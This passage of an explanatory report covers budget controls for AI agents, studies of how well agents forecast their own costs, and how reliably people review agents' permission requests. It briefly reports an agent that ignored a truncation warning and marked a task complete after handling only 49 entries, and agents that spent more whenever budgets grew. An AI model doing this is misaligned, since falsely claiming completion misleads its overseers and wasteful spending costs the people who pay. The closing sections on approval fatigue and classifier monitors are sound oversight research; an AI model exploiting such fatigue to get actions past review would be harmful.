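Microsoft's TokenOps tries to make such corrections automatically. It can allow, change or refuse each request before it goes out. Microsoft calls the changes steering and halts a run only as a last resort, because stopping a legitimate run causes the interruption that the controls should prevent. The rules are ordinary software with no model involved, so the agent does not decide whether to stop itself.

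In one test, Microsoft gave a research agent search results with missing text and hidden prices, so that it could not finish and kept searching. The controls acted in this order:

1. At about 80% of the budget, TokenOps switched to a cheaper model and told the agent to answer from what it had.
2. When the next reply could have exceeded the remaining budget, it limited the reply's length.
3. At the cap, it halted the run. Only an operator could resume it.

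Other rules detect particular faults. If an agent keeps repeating the same action and getting the same result, TokenOps first inserts a correction and then halts the run. This rule might stop the stuck migration agent well before it reached $40. But if the agent tried a different edit each time, the actions would not match, and the rule might not trigger.

Microsoft compared runs with and without TokenOps in 27 trials:

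| | Without TokenOps | With TokenOps |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per run | $0.068 | $0.014 |
| Runs that finished within the cap | 18 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

The 79% saving is large, but it is relative to agents with no controls. A plain hard cap would also have reduced the cost of runaway agents, so the trials do not show how much steering adds. The trials also measure whether runs finished within the cap, and TokenOps does not judge whether an answer is correct. An agent that obeys an instruction to answer from what it has may spend less but give a worse answer. A principal could check this for the migration, where the tests show whether the code works, but it would be much harder for a research report.

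### Returning to half-finished work

If the $40 ran out at midnight, the developer might find 250 of the 400 files changed and the program not working. The agent's files and conversation would be intact, but the company could not use the program until somebody raised the cap so the agent could finish, or undid the changes.

Tool calls may still be running when a session reaches its cap. Anthropic lets the session accept their results, as well as answers to approval questions that were already pending, so the agent doesn't lose the result of a test that started just before the pause. The session rejects new messages until someone changes or removes the budget.

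Resuming after a person's interrupt carries the same risk of a repeated purchase as resuming after a crash. If the developer presses stop just after the agent orders a test server, the agent may order another when it resumes. Graika, jif-oai and Traut addressed this in Codex with the code change *prevent repeating interrupted turns*. An interrupt now adds a marker to the model's conversation showing that the turn was aborted. They also added a test to check that later turns don't repeat the interrupted turn's effects. The marker makes a repeat less likely, but the agent still has to check whether the server exists.

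Avilla's agent resumed successfully, but it was an easy case. It had only gathered sources, so it had no half-changed program to repair and no purchases to check. One run also can't show how often agents resume correctly. A code migration would be a harder test. OpenAI advises having the agent record after each attempt what it changed, what the tests showed and what it plans to try next. Those notes would help in a migration because they would survive even if the agent never got to write a closing summary.

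If the developer raises the cap at eight in the morning, the new amount also has to cover processing the history again, because the cache has expired. For a history of 200,000 tokens, this adds about $1.08 to the first request at the invented prices.

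## Can an agent predict what a task will cost?

The $40 the agent asked for at 6:20 was a forecast, and the developer had no good way to judge it. The approval works as intended if the migration costs $25, but if it costs $90, the run stops partway through the night and waits, however accurately the software tracks spending.

### A test on 500 software tasks

Bai and colleagues had eight models attempt 500 tasks four times each. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real bug reports with the code and tests needed to check a fix. The models ranged from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and newer ones have since replaced them.

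The researchers then had the same agents forecast their own token use. An agent could read the code and run the existing tests, but it had to finish with a forecast instead of a fix. It divided the job into phases, such as reading and debugging, and estimated the input and output tokens for each. Its instructions included one worked example totaling about 1.27 million tokens. Each model made three forecasts per task.

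The forecasts were only loosely related to actual use. The highest correlation was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, on a scale where 1 means that forecasts and actual use lie on a straight rising line and 0 means they have no linear relation. For input tokens, the highest was Kimi K2's 0.38, but the other models' forecasts correlated less with actual use for input than for output.

Every model also underestimated token use, especially for input tokens, where forecasts stayed low even when actual use ran into the millions. The worked example did not cause this. When it was removed, only Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still followed the instruction to estimate. Both underestimated by even more, and the correlations between their forecasts and actual use fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

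Forecasting also used tokens. GPT-5.2's forecasts cost less than 6% as much as the task and Sonnet 4.5's cost 32%, while those from Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the task. For a $40 job, a forecast would cost less than $2.40 with GPT-5.2, about $13 with Sonnet 4.5, and more than $80 with either of the other two. The most expensive forecasts were not the most accurate. An agent that continues with the job in the same conversation could reuse what it read while forecasting.

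### What a correlation of 0.39 allows

Squaring the correlation shows that a straight-line prediction accounts for about 15% of the variation in cost. The forecasts would reduce the typical error by only about 8% compared with quoting the same average for every task.

They are more useful for ranking tasks. If forecasts and costs both followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.39 would give these odds:

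| | By chance | With a correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Of two tasks, the one with the higher forecast costs more | 50% | 63% |
| A task in the top quarter by forecast is also in the top quarter by cost | 25% | 42% |

Real costs include a few very expensive runs, so these odds are only approximate.

Correlation also doesn't measure whether the forecasts are too high or too low overall. An agent that always quoted a tenth of the true cost would have a correlation of 1. A principal with records of past runs could correct that by multiplying every quote by ten, but no single multiplier can correct forecasts that are too high for some tasks and too low for others.

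### Why the cost is hard to forecast

The same agent can spend very different amounts on the same task. Bai and colleagues found that runs of one task differed by a factor of up to 30, though on average the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) found a similar spread in 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 on five tasks from the same collection. With the instructions and settings unchanged, costs typically varied by a factor of 1.34. If costs followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of runs would cost between 75% and 134% of the typical amount, and the most expensive of four such runs would cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest. This kind of variation would almost never produce a 30-fold difference, which suggests that a few runs go wrong in a different way.

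Differences in cost come mostly from how many turns the agent takes. *TurnCost* (2026) analysed 600 published runs and found that the number of turns explained 84% of the variance in the logarithm of cost, while the average size of the tool results explained 4%. An agent can find out how long the files are by inspecting the code, but it can't tell how many of its edits will fail.

When Bai and colleagues ranked each task's four runs by cost, the second-cheapest succeeded slightly more often than the cheapest, but the two most expensive brought no clear further gain and contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. Models also tended to use more tokens on the 100 tasks that all eight models failed than on the 230 that all eight solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi K2. The researchers suggest that the models had no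 reliable way to detect a hopeless task and stop.

A good cost forecast would therefore have to predict whether the agent will get stuck. In the migration, the service the tests depend on went down at two in the morning, and inspecting the code at 6:20 could not have revealed that.

People's estimates of difficulty also predict token use only weakly. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long each task would take a professional developer. Bai and colleagues compared these with token use and found a Kendall's tau of 0.32, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Of the tasks that experts rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

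The principal's choices also change the cost. Smékal found that cutting a full task description down to a short statement of what the user needs raised the cost by about 30% on average, and by 115% on one task. Raising the model's thinking effort from low to maximum increased the average cost of a run from 12 cents to 56 cents. If the principal rewrites the task or changes the settings after approving a quote, the quote may no longer hold.

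### Newer models

In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) repeated the test of agents' own forecasts with six other models, most of them newer. They compared those forecasts with the median number of tokens the same model had used on past tasks of the same type, and with forecasts from a predictor they had trained on past runs. The table gives the average error in tokens for forecasts made before work began on software tasks.

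| Model | Median of past tasks | Agent's own forecast | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 179,000 | 152,000 | 144,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 171,000 | 138,900 | 150,700 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 193,000 | 163,600 | 157,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 232,000 | 194,500 | 212,900 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 284,000 | 221,000 | 192,000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 302,000 | 264,800 | 272,300 |

GPT-5.4 used an average of about 476,000 tokens per task. Its forecasts were off by 32% of that average, while using the median token count as the forecast was off by 38%. For every model and all four types of task in the study, the agents' forecasts had errors 12% to 30% smaller than the median's. Inspecting the task helps, but much of the accuracy comes from knowing how many tokens such tasks usually use.

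The type of task affects prediction accuracy more than the method does. GPT-5.4's average error was 4% of average usage on questions about long documents and 69% on questions that required searching for information. A document's length is known at the start and probably determines most of the usage, but the number of searches isn't known in advance.

Agents were also too confident in their forecasts. Ouyang and colleagues asked them for ranges that should contain the actual token use 90% of the time, but only 53% did. At that rate, a quote such as "$3 to $5" could be wrong on almost half of tasks. The trained predictor's ranges contained the actual use 82% of the time, but they were more than twice as wide.

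Forecasts of time tend to err in the other direction. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three recent models how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, then timed them in separate runs with no limit.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too high | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Typical error, as a factor | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
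| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median actual time | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |

These results are compatible with the low token forecasts, because the models, the tasks and the quantity being forecast were all different. But a principal can't apply the same correction to every estimate. An agent might ask for too few tokens and too many hours on the rented test server. The wording of the question also matters. In a preliminary trial, Claude Fable 5's time estimates were about four times as long for a skilled human as for itself, so the agent needs to be clear about whose time it is estimating.

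### Learning from past runs

Before work starts, the trained predictor's errors are about as large as the agents' own, but it makes a forecast in about two milliseconds and uses no tokens. Across the 24 combinations of model and task type, its average error was 2.2% higher than that of whichever competing method did best in each case. This is a demanding comparison because nobody could know the best method beforehand. The predictor has a clear advantage only after the run has started, when it can revise its forecast.

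A predictor also needs past runs that resemble the new one. When Ouyang and colleagues trained a predictor on runs from one agent program and tested it on another, its forecasts at the start of a run were 4% worse than simply using the second program's median. A company that changes its agent software may have to collect new records.

Smékal tried to predict the cost of a task from only four other tasks. The median error was 161%, and the correlation with actual cost was 0.08. Adding one complete run of the new task at low effort, which cost 11 cents, reduced the median error for that task's other settings to 36% and raised the correlation to 0.72. Ten such runs reduced the error only to 25%.

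But this trial run is an attempt at the whole job. Agents solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, so the work would usually be done by the time a principal had the forecast. The method makes more sense for a job that will run many times, or for deciding whether a more expensive setting is worth trying.

For a large job made of similar parts, a sample could serve the same purpose. The migration agent might convert ten of the 400 files first. If that cost $1, the full conversion would cost about $40, provided the other files were similar and the agent started each batch with a fresh conversation. The sample would not show how much debugging the complete test suite would need at the end.

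Past runs can also provide an upper limit instead of a single figure. In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) limit the number of steps before each task and adjust later limits based on the results. Their method builds on a rule for adjusting how high the limits are set. If the aim is for 90% of tasks to stay within the limit, each task that goes over moves the setting nine times as far towards higher limits as each task that stays within moves it back. The two balance when one task in ten goes over. In their experiments, limits taken straight from a prediction model were too low too often, while close to 90% of tasks stayed within the adjusted limits.

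Spending caps make this kind of learning harder. If a cap stops a run at $6, the records don't show whether it would have cost $7 or $30. To find out, Lotan and colleagues continue a random selection of stopped runs in an isolated environment, at the company's expense. If they continue one in five, they count each miss they find five times to stand in for the runs they didn't continue.

The 90% is also an average over many tasks, so a company with 90 small tasks and ten migrations could reach it even if every migration went over its limit.

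### From a quote to a cap

Suppose an agent quotes $4 for a type of job whose median cost is $6. In an invented set of twenty runs, five cost $4.00, five cost $5.50, five cost $6.50, four cost $9.00 and one costs $30.00. The principal approves a cap somewhat above the quote, and the agent has to ask again when it reaches the cap.

| Cap | Runs that ask for more money | Spending on the $30 run before it asks |
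|---|---|---|
| $6 (1.5 times the quote) | 10 of 20 | $6 |
| $8 (2 times) | 5 of 20 | $8 |
| $12 (3 times) | 1 of 20 | $12 |
| $30 (7.5 times) | none | it never asks |

A cap at 1.5 times the quote equals the median cost here, so the agent has to ask for more money on half the runs. Five of those ten runs need only another 50 cents, four need $3 and one needs $24. The principal can't tell from the request alone how much more a run will need. With a $12 cap, the agent asks only on the $30 run, so a request is a real sign of trouble.

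If the $30 run turns out to be worthless and the principal would have refused to continue it, the agent wastes $12 under the looser cap instead of $6 under the tighter one. Over twenty runs, the principal risks that extra $6 to avoid nine requests, or about 67 cents per request. That is what 40 seconds of a developer's time costs at $60 an hour. But if five runs in twenty went as badly, the extra risk would be $30, and the tighter cap would look better.

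If the median past run of a job cost 1.5 times what the agent quoted, the software could correct a $4 quote to $6. Half the runs would still cost more than $6, so the software could show $6 as the likely cost and ask for permission to spend up to $12.

If the migration quoted at $40 followed the same pattern at ten times the scale, a $60 cap would mean that on half of all mornings the developer found the job stopped and in need of more budget. With a $120 cap, the job would finish nineteen times out of twenty, and the remaining runs would stop at $120.

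### Flagging the expensive tasks

Bai and colleagues accept that agents can't yet give exact quotes, but argue that a rough forecast can still pick out expensive tasks. A provider could then warn the user, ask for explicit approval or offer another way of running the task. It could start cheaper tasks without asking.

At a correlation of 0.39, this would help only somewhat. If the software flagged the 25 tasks with the highest forecasts out of 100, it would catch about 11 of the 25 most expensive, compared with about six if it chose at random. The other 14 would start without approval, so they would still need a cap. A person's rough rating of difficulty might work at least as well. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a Kendall's tau of 0.32 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48, although the conversion is approximate because a rating with only three or four levels produces ties.

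Models can fail even to judge which of two tasks will take longer when the one that looks more complex is not necessarily slower. In tests on such pairs in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), models did no better than chance, and sometimes worse.

Ranking is easier when tasks differ greatly in size. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tasks ranged from exam questions to research projects lasting hours, and the forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times. In their earlier trial with one type of programming task, forecasts clustered more towards the middle. A flag is therefore more likely to separate a 400-file migration from a spelling correction than to rank two similar bug fixes correctly.

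## Can the forecast be corrected while the agent works?

By midnight, the agent migrating the library has much more information than it had at 6:20, including a record of how many files it has changed, what they cost and which tests still fail. The agent or its software could use that record to revise the $40 forecast, then stop or ask for more money before the run reaches its cap.

### A new range at every turn

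Lin and colleagues call this progressive interval estimation. After each turn, the agent gives a lower and an upper bound on what it still has to spend, or answers "impossible" if it can no longer finish within the budget. The width of the range shows how uncertain the agent is, and an answer of "impossible" gives the principal a reason to stop the run.

Their scoring rule rewards ranges that are both correct and narrow. Suppose an agent that eventually succeeds still needs *R* tokens, and its range runs from *L* to *U*. If *R* lies inside the range,

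score = 1 − (*U* − *L*)/*R*

with a minimum of zero. If *R* lies outside the range, or the agent answered "impossible", the score is zero. For an agent that needs another 100,000 tokens:

| Answer | Contains 100,000? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 to 110,000 | yes | 0.80 |
| 60,000 to 120,000 | yes | 0.40 |
| 40,000 to 150,000 | yes | 0 |
| 70,000 to 95,000 | no | 0 |
| "Impossible" | no range | 0 |

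The third answer is correct but scores no better than a wrong one, so the rule discourages caution. Suppose the agent's remaining token use is equally likely to be anywhere between 100,000 and 300,000. The range with the highest average score is about 193,000 to 300,000, which contains the actual number only 54% of the time. So if an agent's ranges often miss under this rule, that doesn't prove it misjudged its own uncertainty.

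The researchers tested models on recorded runs. They let each agent work without a budget and logged every turn. Then they gave the same model the history up to a certain turn, its spending so far and a budget, and asked for the range. They could check each answer against the rest of the recording. Asking during live work would have mixed the tokens used for forecasting with those used for the task.

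### Optimistic estimates and late alarms

The test covered five models: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Newer models have since replaced most of them. Each model worked in four environments.

| Environment | Budget | Recorded runs per model | Ranges that contained the actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 2,500 tokens | 128 | 9% to 46% |
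| Search-R1, questions that need several searches | 3,500 tokens | 128 | 0% to 37% |
| SWE-bench, software bugs | tokens, set from past runs | 64 | 7% to 44% |
| The simulated warehouse | dollars, weeks and storage space | 128 | 17% to 50% |

Estimates were too low more often than too high in all 20 combinations of model and environment. Agents also underestimate their token use before they start, so seeing the work progress did not remove the bias.

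On failing runs, the models were also late to predict failure. After 60% of the budget had been used, they still rated more than 70% of these runs as feasible. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget was left to save.

Later estimates weren't reliably better than earlier ones. On Sokoban, Gemini's score for judging feasibility was 21.9 points higher across all turns than on the first turn alone, while Qwen's score on SWE-bench was 12.5 points lower. The most capable agents also weren't the best forecasters. Claude Opus 4.7 fixed more of the SWE-bench bugs than GPT-5.2 (72% versus 58%), but its ranges contained the actual cost less often (30% of the time versus 44%).

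Training helped much more with the yes-or-no judgement than with the range. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Sokoban. Its accuracy at telling feasible runs from infeasible ones rose from 25.5% to about 90%. But even after a second stage of training, its ranges contained the actual number of tokens used only 47% of the time. A version trained to give very wide ranges captured the actual number more than 90% of the time, but those ranges spanned up to 2,000 tokens on a task with a budget of 2,500.

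The same kind of training reached 57% on the search questions and 79% in the warehouse, so the 47% is not a general ceiling. On SWE-bench, it reached 0%. A trained model kept only 17% to 36% of its score when moved to a different task, so a company would probably have to train a forecaster on its own kind of work.

### Stopping when the model answers "impossible"

An imperfect forecast can still save money. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the software had ended each run the first time the model forecast "impossible". This would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

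| Environment | Tokens saved on failed runs | Checks that gave a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 11% to 48% | 0% to 1.5% |
| Search-R1 | 0% to 19% | 0% to 1.2% |
| SWE-bench | 7% to 51% | 0% |
| Warehouse | 42% to 91% | 3.9% to 14.8% |

The warehouse raises the overall savings figure. GPT-5.2 saved 64% overall, but no more than 31% in any of the other three environments. The warehouse has no natural point of failure, so the researchers paired recorded runs with cash targets and limits, and made half of those combinations unreachable. Some were so far out of reach that an agent could have recognised them early. SWE-bench is a better guide to the library migration. The researchers found no false alarms on SWE-bench, but they checked at most 512 points per model.

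Whether the rule pays depends on what a finished job is worth. Suppose 100 runs cost $40 each and 30 of them fail. If the rule halves the spending on the failures, it saves $600. If it also stops three runs that would have succeeded, the principal saves $200 for each job lost. That is a poor trade if each job is worth $1,000 and nobody restarts it. The software could instead pause the run and ask the principal, so that a false alarm would only delay the job.

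The savings also exclude the cost of asking the agent for estimates. In the earlier example of a hundred-request bill, asking separately after every request would mean resending the whole history each time. Even with caching and replies of only 100 tokens, this would add about $7.40 to a bill of $9.82. Asking after every tenth request would add about 80 cents. Having the agent include an estimate in each ordinary reply would add about 66 cents, but Lin and colleagues left estimates during live work to future research.

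### Forecasting from the record of the run

Software can revise a forecast without querying the model, most simply by assuming that the agent will keep spending at the same rate. If the first 100 of 400 files cost $12, the other 300 should cost $36. In the simulated warehouse, this method often predicted total spending as well as the agents did, although the agents were usually better at predicting storage use.

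But a straight-line forecast is too low, because later requests carry more conversation history. In the worked bill, the first ten requests cost 53 cents. At that rate a hundred would cost $5.30, but the actual cost is $9.82.

TokenCast, the trained predictor from Ouyang and colleagues, allows for this growth. It divides a run into segments of one or more consecutive requests and describes each segment by three numbers:

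- *n*, the number of requests
- *g*, how much the conversation grows
- *b*, the tokens used beyond reading the segment's starting history once per request

When segment *B* follows segment *A*, the combined segment has

*n* = *n*ₐ + *n*ᵦ, *g* = *g*ₐ + *g*ᵦ, *b* = *b*ₐ + *b*ᵦ + *n*ᵦ*g*ₐ

The last term is the number of tokens used to reread *A*'s additions at every request in *B*. In the worked bill, the first ten requests start with 20,000 tokens of history and use 295,000 tokens in total, so *b* is 295,000 − 10 × 20,000 = 95,000. They add 20,000 tokens to the conversation. The next ten requests do the same amount of new work but use 495,000 tokens. The difference is *n*ᵦ*g*ₐ = 10 × 20,000 = 200,000 tokens.

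This arithmetic is exact for a finished run. During a run, the predictor must estimate the three numbers for the remaining work. It uses many small decision trees, trained on past runs, that take in recent token use, test results and the items left on the agent's to-do list. It makes one forecast by combining segments and another by predicting the remaining total directly, and another model combines the two forecasts.

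In one run, GPT-5.4 repaired a bug in 21 requests, and the forecast of total use changed as follows:

| Point in the run | Forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | 195,000 tokens | 105,000 to 334,000 |
| After request 14, when a check failed | 282,000 tokens | 191,000 to 368,000 |
| After request 15, when a workaround let the check pass | 252,000 tokens | 212,000 to 299,000 |
| Actual total | 243,000 tokens | |

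After the check passed, the agent used another 92,000 tokens, 38% of the total, to review its changes and prepare the submission. A principal who saw the passing check might have assumed the job was almost finished.

Once the agent had started work, the predictor's error was on average about 28% lower than that of whichever competing method did best. For GPT-5.4 on software tasks, the predictor's forecasts of the remaining tokens were off by an average of 80,000. The agent's own forecasts were off by 126,000, barely better than the 130,000 from using the median of past runs. The predictor took about 33 milliseconds in total over a typical run of about two minutes.

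However, much of the improvement during a run comes from having less left to predict. The predictor's average error on these tasks was 30% of average use before the run began and 28% of average remaining use once the run had begun. A principal who hears at midnight that the migration needs another $20 should still expect that figure to be off by several dollars.

The predictor's 90% ranges contained the actual figure 91% of the time during runs, compared with 77% for the agents' own ranges. The predictor's ranges were also about 1.6 times as wide, and would probably score poorly under the rule that Lin and colleagues used. They are still more useful for deciding whether $40 will be enough, because the actual figure falls outside them less often.

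On a type of task absent from its training data, the predictor had 47% higher error during runs than the agents' own forecasts. After the researchers added 20 tasks of that type to the training data, its error was 15% lower.

The stuck migration agent would be a hard case for the predictor. One input is the number of requests without progress, but any edit or test run counts as progress. An agent that keeps editing and testing while a service is down would appear to be advancing. The predictor also receives the numbers of passed and failed tests, so its forecast might still rise if past runs had got stuck similarly.

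### Stopping a run before it reaches the cap

Ouyang and colleagues also used the forecasts to limit token use in a replay of 288 recorded GPT-5.4 runs. After each request, the software added the tokens already used to the forecast of how many more the run would use, and stopped the run if the sum exceeded the budget. The researchers compared this with a fixed budget, which lets every run continue until it finishes or reaches the cap, and with the same stopping rule applied to the agent's own forecasts. The table gives averages over seven budgets.

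| Method | Runs that reached their recorded end | Tokens spent on the task, per run | Tokens spent on forecasting, per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 59.9% | 215,000 | none |
| Trained predictor | 59.9% | 173,000 | none |
| Agent's own forecasts | 44.1% | 134,000 | 166,000 |

The trained predictor did not change the share of runs that finished at any budget, and the average saving across the seven budgets was 21.3%. The saving was 34.6% at the tightest budget, where only 30% of runs could finish, and 7.8% at the loosest, where 90% could. Few runs are on course to exceed a generous budget, so there is little to save.

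The agent's own forecasts used more tokens than they saved. The forecasts and the work together averaged 300,000 tokens per run, and fewer runs finished. Many of those tokens might qualify for the cache discount, so the loss in dollars could be smaller.

An agent can reach the recorded end of a run without fixing the bug. GPT-5.4 solved only about 40% of the software tasks in the study, so many completed runs were failures. The control removes runs that look too expensive, whereas the "impossible" rule is meant to remove runs that won't succeed.

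It also assumes that the principal would never raise the budget. Suppose the migration agent has spent $25 by midnight and the software forecasts another $30. A fixed $40 cap would let the agent spend another $15 and then stop with the migration unfinished. Pausing at midnight saves that $15 if the developer would refuse to pay more. If the developer would approve the full $55, pausing only delays the work until someone answers.

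### Does showing the balance improve an agent's choices?

An agent might manage its budget better if it could see how much was left, and advisory budgets such as Anthropic's token countdown depend on this. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and reading pages. After every tool result, the software showed the agent how many calls to each tool it had used and how many remained. It also told the agent to make the best use of them, and at the start it gave advice on how to use the tools at different budget levels.

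With a limit of 100 calls per tool, accuracy rose in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Some of these gains were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set, the researchers also varied the limit:

| Limit per tool | Balance shown? | Correct answers | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
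| 10 calls | no | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| 10 calls | yes | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |
| 30 calls | no | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| 100 calls | no | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that an agent limited to 10 calls and shown its balance did as well as one limited to 100 calls without seeing its balance, at 31% lower cost. But with the limit held at 10 calls, showing the balance raised the cost by 31%, because the agent ran more searches and read more pages. The cost per correct answer was about the same, at 50 cents without the balance and 53 cents with it. Seeing the balance seems to have led the agent to use more of its allowance. This is useful when agents give up too soon, but it is not a way to reduce the bill.

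The researchers also built a fuller system that shows the model its remaining budget, plans its searches, checks proposed answers and starts again if any budget is left. With 100 calls per tool, this system raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the same questions from 12.6% to 24.6%. Showing the remaining budget alone raised it to only 14.6%, so most of the gain came from the other parts.

Any sentence added to an agent's instructions can change its behaviour, so *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) compared coding agents given a sentence about their budget with agents given a sentence containing no useful information. Under an enforced cap, the budget sentence had no more effect than the other. The cap itself cut the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179 and lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points.

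This result weakens the case for simply telling an agent its limit, but it doesn't directly contradict the search experiment. One sentence in the instructions gives an agent less information than a balance updated after every tool call. The coding tasks were also short, and an agent has more chances to use a balance over hundreds of requests. However, the search experiment had no placebo, so its gains may have come partly from the added advice.

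*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents change their choices when the budget changes. Tool prices ranged from 4 units for inspecting a tool to 520 for calling in a person, with a simple search at 18 and a deep research service at 260. On 115 questions that needed the deep research service, GPT-5.4 never used it when the budget was too small to cover it. It used the service on one question when the budget was large enough, and on three when the budget was larger still.

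Larger budgets also led to unnecessary spending. On 72 questions that a cheap search could answer, all three models tested spent more as the budget grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro's use of the deep research service rose from 1.4% to 19.4% of these questions. Wu and colleagues ran each question only once per budget, but the pattern suggests that the agents took the limit into account without assessing whether the next purchase was worth its price.

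An agent can also misjudge the job so badly that its remaining budget doesn't matter. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens to build efficient, reusable solutions to large tasks. One agent opened a file with millions of entries, and the tool showed the first 49 lines with a warning that the output was truncated. The agent ignored the warning, answered those 49 entries and marked the task complete with about 4.95 million tokens left. When the researchers removed the limit for runs that had exhausted it, some agents improved substantially, but many weak results had nothing to do with tracking the budget.

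Software outside the model can take over some of these decisions. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) describes a controller that estimates whether the next unit of budget is best used for another search, splitting the question into parts, or answering. The controller helped in tests with three models and four budget levels, but not uniformly, and a larger budget did not always produce better answers. If the agent had already followed the wrong sources, carefully controlling the final answer could not fix the result.

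## How carefully do people review approval requests?

An estimate-then-approve budget protects the principal only if they consider the request before approving it. If the developer approves $40 without reading what it is for, a better forecast makes no difference. Most of the evidence on how people respond to agents' requests comes from permission prompts, which ask whether the agent may run a particular command or change a particular file.

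### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of a routine one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so approving it did no damage.

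The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode, an automated classifier that replaces most prompts in Claude Code, blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

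The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline in care as requests accumulate is called approval fatigue. But it explains only a small part of why the testers approved so many dangerous commands. If every tester had kept to the early rate of 17%, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143, and still approved more than 870.

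Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers also had none of their own files or passwords at risk, and a developer might check a command more carefully on their own machine. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful than usual. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and published the results when it made that product the default for most individual and team plans.

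### What people do in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That figure alone doesn't prove that they review carelessly, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If 3% of commands were unwanted, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. The planted command is better evidence because the right answer was known.

Many users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands an agent uses to run programs. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

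People describe themselves as more careful than the experiment suggests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

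Being careful about an agent's code doesn't seem to make people careful about its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 105 carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of those 105, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The type of action developers most often approved without close review was access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, which is probably how the migration agent would rent a test server.

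Similar changes may happen over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public software projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of code written by people fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

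The researchers favour habituation as the explanation, but they can't rule out that the reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more. The agents received updates during the study, and reviewers would approve better code more often and comment on it less.

### When more requests make review worse

If reviewers get tired, every unnecessary request makes them less likely to catch a dangerous one later. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with software that gives each proposed action a risk score, then either lets it run or sends it to a person. The model gives the person's reliability as

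*r*(ℓ) = max(*r*ₘᵢₙ, 1 − *s* · max(0, ℓ − *C*))

Here ℓ is the number of requests reviewed so far, and *C* is the number the person can handle before getting tired. Each request beyond *C* lowers reliability by *s*, which Turan sets at 0.02, until reliability reaches a minimum, *r*ₘᵢₙ, of 0.2. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, half of those around the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

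Turan applied the model to 125 actions, chosen to include many difficult cases. With a capacity of 25, the results were:

| Share of actions sent to the reviewer | Share of dangerous actions that got through |
|---|---|
| 64%, the safest setting | 42% |
| 100% | 57% |

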